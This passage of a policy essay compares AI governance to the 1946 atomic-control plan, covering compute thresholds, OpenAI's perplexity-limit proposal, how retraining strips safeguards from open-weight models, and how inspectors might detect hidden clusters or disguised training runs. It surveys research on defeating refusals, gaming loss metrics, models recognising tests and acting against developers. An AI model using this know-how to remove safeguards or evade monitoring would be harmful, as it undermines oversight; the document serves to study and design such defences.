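In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated *h* at about eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. The table starts on the day a law sets its line at 10²⁶ FLOP, with a capability that takes exactly that much compute.

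| Time since the law | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

At the central rate, legislators would have to lower the line tenfold about every 27 months to keep covering the same capability. Anthropic proposed a tenfold cut nine months after California's governor signed SB 53, though the law's original figure may simply have been too high.

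At the central rate, a developer could now match GPT-4 without exceeding even MIRI's much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 is 45 months old, so by the same calculation, matching it would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. This helps explain why MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms.

The estimate drew on language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning. The decay is probably faster now than estimated, although no single rate is likely to fit every size of model.

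Legislators also have to decide what a line is for. Belfield describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that should rise over time, so that it always covers only a handful of the largest systems. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor the leading companies, but a line meant to keep a dangerous capability out of private hands has to fall as developers learn to reach that capability with less computing power. The board did not have this problem with uranium, because bomb designers could save some material but could not cut the requirement by two-thirds every year.

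### Lines based on the size of a cluster

A government could instead limit how many chips an owner may connect. This limit would cover pretraining, post-training and running finished models. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can reconstruct a training run from a company's files.

MIRI's draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in monitored facilities. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If developers get 40% of that in practice, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a much higher threshold, requiring reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

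The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each compute line in 90 days, at the same 40%. It assumes 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training compute | H100s needed | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 320,000 | 450 MW |

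A cluster of 32,000 chips is a large industrial site. A cluster of 320 draws less power than the 0.6 MW centrifuge plant, which could pass for any small factory, and newer chips would make the cluster smaller still. As algorithms improve, dangerous work can be done with fewer chips, so it moves up the table from sites that are hard to hide to sites that are easy to hide.

backslashN saw McCandlish's figures as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have let researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that monitors covered every cluster big enough to use them. If clusters outside the system can soon train a dangerous model, publication would help exactly the people the monitors cannot see.

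A very low limit would also have drawbacks. Sixteen H100s sold for roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so a university department or a hospital group might well own more than that. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, unless capable models have already spread or algorithms become efficient enough to need so little hardware. They rate the technology for restricting consumer computing as low in readiness, which is their grade for measures without a working prototype.

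### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Measuring the model itself would avoid some of these problems, because the result would reflect better algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. He also published OpenAI's scores, although laboratories normally keep theirs secret.

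A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*th token that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones. He also expected models to become better at recognising tests. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

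Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not name the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The board also left the power to move its line unsettled, but it at least proposed a body that could study the question.

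### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

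His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
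| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss subtler ones.

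Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

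Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the company's progress in that time. Pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.2, so a limit would restrict more now.

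In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI would progress under a limit on perplexity. He found that the capability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, which he doubts can be assumed, two years under a perplexity limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it.

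Laboratories' scores are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per token. If two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 1.8 per word, one that uses 1.5 tokens per word would have a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that uses 2 tokens per word would have a loss of 0.9. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every model on the same texts.

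They still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company that then broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the algorithms, could catch up very quickly, so they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

Kaplan wants to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside the laboratories. These measures are closer to what people fear, but most of them are available only once the model exists, and governments originally chose compute because of that weakness. A company might also train or prompt a model to do badly on a test. Engineers can read loss during pretraining, however, and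 stop the run. An agreement would probably need both a limit on loss, to stop a run early, and capability tests, to decide what happens to the resulting model.

### Reserving a kind of work

The board sorted atomic work by activity, and the activity that most worries these companies is AI research by AI systems. If models can improve their successors with little human help, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, laboratories wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of the same concern.

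This line would cover automated research, which compute limits miss and which is a likely source of the algorithms that make those limits less effective over time. It would not stop someone from using an existing model to attack a power grid.

The activity is also hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to speed up some code may be improving a product, the next training run, or both. Barnett and colleagues judge that defining and prohibiting dangerous research on algorithms would take significant effort. The board avoided this kind of difficulty by leaving intent out of its definitions. Amodei's waiting period partly does the same, because it depends on which model the company uses and when, and computer logs can record both. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

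### Five activities, sorted by the board's method

The board's three problems were obtaining raw material, producing fissile material and making weapons. The rough equivalents for AI would be assembling enough advanced chips, training a model with dangerous capabilities, and putting that model to dangerous use, including using it to build a stronger one. As in 1946, an activity that solves any of these problems counts as dangerous, whatever its operators intend.

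| Activity | Side of the line | Reason | Closest atomic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that only reads X-rays | Safe | Solves none of the problems | Radioactive tracers |
| Fine-tuning a small, weak model on eight chips for a day | Safe | Small quantity | Small research reactor |
| Offering a leading model to the public through a company's own servers | Marginal | Depends on safeguards and supervision | Large power reactor on denatured fuel |
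| Pretraining a general model at the frontier | Dangerous | Makes the dangerous material | Enrichment plant |
| Letting AI systems run AI research | Dangerous | May produce a stronger model and make the line obsolete | Research on atomic explosives |

The X-ray model is safe because it can only read X-rays, however large the hospital that uses it. The fine-tuning case relies on an exemption for small amounts of computation. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak perform about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, or about 1/3,600 of MIRI's cap. But the exemption works only if the original model is weak, because someone who starts from a leading model already has nearly all the work done, like the owner of uranium enriched to 19.75%.

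The public service is the hardest activity to classify and the most important to the economy. One reason to allow it under licence is that a company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, much as the Authority could have stopped supplying fuel. It is a separate and harder question whether safeguards inside the model could prevent dangerous uses, as the board expected denaturing to do.

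The sorting classes frontier pretraining as dangerous but does not define where the frontier begins. An agreement would still need a numerical threshold for that, and the threshold would become less useful over time.

### The objection that AI cannot be divided

Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons say they are misguided because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found this objection in several of the critics' papers. Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technologies leads to a similar conclusion.

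The Authority could have leased fuel that was physically different from bomb material, but with a general AI model, the harmless and dangerous products may be the same file. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find it for a thief. An agreement that reserved every such model would take away much of what makes AI useful, but releasing the models would also make their dangerous uses available.

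The usual reply is to draw the line at production and leave most uses alone. An enrichment plant can also serve both peaceful and military purposes, and the board reserved the plant but not the electricity made from its fuel. Thousands of firms use advanced models, but Belfield counted only five to ten companies that could train one and that governments would therefore need to regulate. This is a good answer while training stays expensive. A line at 10²⁶ FLOP affects a few very rich companies, but if it has to drop to 10²⁴, it affects anyone with a few hundred chips, including many universities, and the objection again becomes much harder to answer.

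Aguirre wants to prevent AI systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, and he would add legal liability as a system comes closer to having all three properties. His proposal would permit both a very capable system that works only on proteins and a general assistant that acts only when asked. Its weak point is autonomy, because a customer can often turn an assistant into an agent by adding software that feeds its output back to it and lets it use other programs.

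Hatz reports that Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach and revive the 1946 idea of international control. They admit that it would take a great deal of sovereignty from governments and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may require something as ambitious as the early atomic proposals. If an international body owned the most advanced models, it could supervise all their uses, so the inability to separate safe uses from dangerous ones would matter less.

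The board rejected a full monopoly on atomic energy even though hardly anyone outside the laboratories used it at the time. An international owner of advanced AI would have to decide which hospitals, banks and armies could use it, and for what. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that leaving control to a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries that have the technology and those that do not.

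Hatz defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative. On the evidence of 2026, a line set in FLOP and never revised would fail. A line that an expert body could lower every year is more likely to work, but each reduction would cover more companies and laboratories that had been working lawfully until then, and they would have good reason to resist it.

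## Whether a widely shared AI model can be made harmless

The weights of an open-weight model are the numbers set during its training. Once they are public, the developer can't monitor how people use the model, revoke their access or recall it, so any protection has to be built into the weights themselves. The board hoped denaturing would protect reactor fuel in much the same way once the fuel was out of the Authority's control.

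An AI counterpart of denaturing would have to remove a dangerous ability, such as expert help with biological weapons, while leaving the model useful for ordinary work. It would also have to make restoring that ability slow, expensive or easy to detect, even for someone who has the weights and can change them. Denaturing was supposed to do this by forcing a country to build a separation plant. The equivalent for a model is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, which requires far less equipment.

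### Why refusals fail this test

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. This changes how a model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone with the weights can train it to comply again. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b shortly before the company released it. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Many companies also run separate programs that screen questions and answers, but people who run a model on their own computers can leave those out.

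*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. It also notes that OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

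### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched every document for a list of risky biology terms. If a document contained at least two, a small classifier model decided whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, which came to 8 or 9% of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

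The filtered models then answered non-hazardous questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. In the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered their scores in the ordinary multiple-choice format, though by less than the best methods applied after training did. O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

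They then retrained the filtered models on text about the removed subject. The models resisted up to 305 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

Anthropic got a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a weapons-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing alone would earn 25%, the filter removed this share of what the model knew:

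(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost third. General knowledge, science and programming showed no significant loss. They also found that the classifier that scored best on made-up test documents did not help on real ones, and adding it to the filter slightly raised the weapons score.

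The filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably did better partly because it removed far more than it had to. According to a figure quoted in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), fewer than half of the documents its classifier flagged were hazardous. Removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents can preserve more of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. The largest model was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Removing words and phrases also made the models slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject they were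 meant to retain.

Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for open models that work with genes and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. Until that study, nobody had measured how well such filtering still works after a biological model is retrained.

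### Unlearning after training

Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who discovers a danger later would have to start again. Unlearning methods work on a finished model. A common one, representation misdirection, scrambles the model's internal activity when the target subject comes up and is designed to leave the rest unchanged.

Unlearning often appears to work very well until somebody retrains the model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered models but began to recover almost as soon as retraining started. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing their word-by-word filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing the unlearning. Undoing ordinary document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, so filtering's advantage over unlearning is not always large.

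*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred updates to the weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 updates, probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model would have to learn it from scratch.

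### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but keeps the knowledge in parts of the model that can be erased. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts, which the researchers set to zero afterwards.

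Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to an ordinary model's level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, or 3.7% of the total, so an attacker would need two-thirds of that amount. The method made general training 5 or 6% less efficient, but labelling mistakes affected it less, because biology text that the classifier missed still tended to change mainly the reserved parts.

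Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming in separate removable modules. A developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. Retraining almost completely undid an unlearning method tested for comparison. Deletion also worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

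This comes closer to the board's plan than filtering does, because a developer could keep the complete model for vetted laboratories and release only a version without the dangerous modules. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any production model or tested it on the largest models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, which is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with them.

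### Training a model to resist retraining

Some researchers try to make a model's weights hard to retrain. An early method, from 2024, trained the model against a simulated attacker. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. Other groups had found that models trained this way resisted retraining poorly, and that they became less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

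A newer method is harder to undo than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary ones. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to return to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. General ability hardly declined, though performance in biology fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

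The twentyfold improvement is large, but it started from a very small number. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which the model originally trained.

### No settled figure for resistance

The table compares the amount of retraining with the amount of data each model was originally trained on. In the last two studies, the figure is the amount of retraining needed to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, so their figure is only the most they tried.

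| Study | Parameters | Method | Retraining, in tokens | Share of original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtering | Resisted 305 million | 0.055% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering | 85–92 million | 2.3–2.5% |
| | | Confinement | 92 million | 2.5% |
| | | Unlearning | 13 million | 0.35% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
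| | | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| | | Filtering and unlearning | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |

For filtering alone, the shares differ by a factor of several thousand. The studies used different subjects, filters and tests, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's most efficient settings. Comparisons within each study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Nobody can yet give a general figure for how much retraining a filtered model will withstand.

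The figure from *Deep Ignorance* may also be too generous. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish within about 300 training updates. The retest involved only a few trials on one pair of models, so it does not prove that filtering is useless. But the paper also proves mathematically that a model's lack of information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

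The scientists of 1946 were in a better position because they could estimate a minimum delay from the physics of separating isotopes, which was the same for every country. Researchers can measure an AI model's resistance only against the attacks they have thought of so far, and a cleverer attack can suddenly lower their estimate.

### Seventeen hours against one to three years

Even at face value, the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is small beside the 1946 estimate. The retraining came to this share of the original training data:

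305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%, or about 1/1,800

It took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, against one to three years for denatured uranium.

| | Denatured uranium | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment needed to undo it | A separation plant | Two chips in the test |
| Time | One to three years | More than 17 hours in the test |
| Work left, as a share of the whole | 10% for fuel at 19.75%, 29% for fuel at 5% | More than 0.055% in the test |
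| Visible to outsiders | Probably, if inspectors can search | Hardly |
| How often somebody must undo it | For every batch of fuel | Once, after which anyone can copy the result |

The 17 hours is a lower limit, since the models were still resisting when the test ended. But longer resistance would not help much by itself. At the same speed, two chips would take a year to process about 157 billion tokens, or 29% of the original training data. No known method makes a model resist nearly that much training. Even if one did, an attacker with 200 chips could finish in less than four days.

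Two chips are also far below the 16 H100s above which MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring. Retraining a model looks like any other small computing job, so it gives no danger signal of the kind a separation plant did. One person can publish the restored weights for everybody, so the barrier has to hold against the most capable attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount", but they expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The stand-in documents they used, along with the accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous documents would probably be harder to collect, because it takes experts to recognise them. This is a good argument when applied to amateurs. People with enough expertise to collect the data would have less trouble, but they also need the model's help less. It is still unknown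 how good the data has to be.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker was skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, and they used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model better at biology and hacking.

The retrained model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On average it still did no better than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retraining barely improved the model's hacking. On simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 could complete any exercise without hints.

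According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. The researchers also found that other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so releasing this one would add little danger.

OpenAI had cut some of the biology data in the model's pretraining by about half, but this seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. Halving the data on a subject evidently does not work as well as removing it.

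The case for release therefore depended on the model being too weak to be very dangerous, and hardly at all on a barrier inside it. The nuclear equivalent would be distributing material judged too poor for a weapon even after the recipient had processed it. That is a sound reason to release a model, and testing a retrained version is much more informative than counting refusals. But the reason stops applying as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach the High level. They also warned against judging each release only by what is already available, because a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous one.

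### Information supplied from outside

A filtered model lacks certain knowledge but can still use information supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions about risky biology, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage that contained each answer. Adding an unlearning method to the filter prevented this, until the researchers also retrained the model. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

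One partial defence is that a model adds little if it finds the dangerous passage with a search engine, because its user could do the same. This holds for a question with a one-line answer. It is less convincing for a model that can combine fifty papers into a plan and explain what to do when a step goes wrong, and models are getting better at that.

O'Brien, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* project, has since written that filtering alone is not enough and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. In his view, the remedy would be models that can neither learn the dangerous subject nor reason about it when someone supplies the text, which he thinks will require new science.

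Denaturing had no equivalent weakness. Someone who had denatured uranium and a library of physics books still had to separate the isotopes.

### Narrow knowledge and general skills

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on facts that appear in a small and recognisable part of the data, as some of the knowledge behind biological weapons does. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with tendencies such as producing abusive language, which need no special facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate, perhaps because the models had never learned to recognise what they were supposed to avoid.

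Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because attack and defence require nearly the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming.

In the OpenAI study, gpt-oss-120b failed at hacking exercises mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas too soon. It did not fail for lack of facts about hacking. A model that gets better at long tasks in general will therefore probably get better at hacking too, and removing any particular set of documents from its training data would not prevent this.

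The same applies to planning and scientific research. Automated AI research, which the board's method put on the dangerous side when applied to AI work, depends on these abilities. Cybersecurity was one of the modular method's four subjects, but its developers measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

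### What a short delay is worth

Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think the practical aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult. The scientists of April 1946 likewise valued denaturing because it would gain time.

The case for filtering on these terms is fairly strong for biology. Filtering costs little, seems to do little harm to other abilities, and survives the ordinary fine-tuning that businesses do for harmless purposes. It also stops people who would misuse a model but lack the skill or patience to retrain it. As with nuclear fuel, technical barriers work better against a casual thief than against a government or a well-organised group.

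The value of the delay depends on what others do with it. In the 1946 plan, the delay was meant to give other countries time to notice the separation plant and respond. Nobody is likely to notice someone retraining a model, so the delay is useful mainly for general preparation, such as the measures against biological and cyber attacks that Wallace and colleagues recommend. That preparation has to start when the developer releases the model, because there may be no later warning.

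Filtering and removable modules are probably more useful in models that companies keep on their own servers. A customer who got past a hosted model's refusals would have less access to dangerous knowledge, and the company can decide who may retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a separate database of sensitive information and withhold it from everyone else. Denaturing was useful only while countries had no separation plants of their own. A company can meet a similar condition if it keeps its weights private, but not if it publishes them, because thousands of people already have the equipment for retraining.

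## Danger signals and warning time for an AI agreement

The closest AI equivalent of an unauthorised uranium mine is an undeclared computing cluster. The board wanted to make such a mine illegal whatever happened to its ore. An AI agreement could likewise require owners to declare every group of chips above a set size. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster could then identify a violation without working out what it was computing.

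### Which signals are violations in themselves

| What inspectors see | A violation by itself? | What they would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared cluster above the limit | Yes | Its size |
| A sale of advanced chips outside a compulsory register | Yes, if the agreement bans such sales | The type of chip |
| An unusually large but lawful chip purchase | No | Where the chips went |
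| Unexplained electricity use or heat | No | That the building contains AI chips |
| A declared centre running a forbidden job | No | What the chips were computing |
| Inspectors expelled or their meters disconnected | Yes | Nothing more |

A declared centre poses the same problem as a national enrichment plant under inspection, because lawful and forbidden work use the same machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that says it is spending $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The claim is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the company is breaking the agreement.

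MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors monitor declared centres continuously. If they could not be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. This partly restores the board's kind of danger signal, because a chip running when it should be off is a violation whatever it is computing.

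### What inspectors could detect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. One image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

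The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected.

Sales records cover more chips but do not always show where the chips are. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

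American export controls have tested this method in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half the smuggled computing power left no public trace. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total. A compulsory register that tracked each chip from the factory would probably work better, but it could not recover chips that had already disappeared.

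Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft, would draw about 26 kW with cooling. That is as much as twenty American homes, and the chips would draw it day and night. Few businesses use power so steadily, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and British Columbia's utility cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80% after it began comparing power line readings with customers' meters.

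Where the readings settle nothing, inspectors would have to visit. Suppose a training run uses *m* of *N* possible sites and inspectors visit *n* of them at random. The chance that they miss every one is roughly:

(1 − n/N)^m

A small run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, Parshall estimates about 800 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 40,000 for 10²⁵. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. These estimates are for the United States and assume that a visit to the right site always succeeds and that the electricity data are honest. A government hiding its own cluster could falsify the data, so the method is better suited to catching companies than governments.

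Inspectors at a declared centre could put a power meter on the incoming cable, outside the operator's control. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes more power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looked for this rhythm at a centre that was supposed to be running only finished models. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest centre would still set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's readings together. With a day's readings, the meter detected at least 87% of runs under the most effective disguise tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training under this disguise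 took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter, and the meter would be less useful at a centre permitted to train some models.

| Method | What it could find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW | In use |
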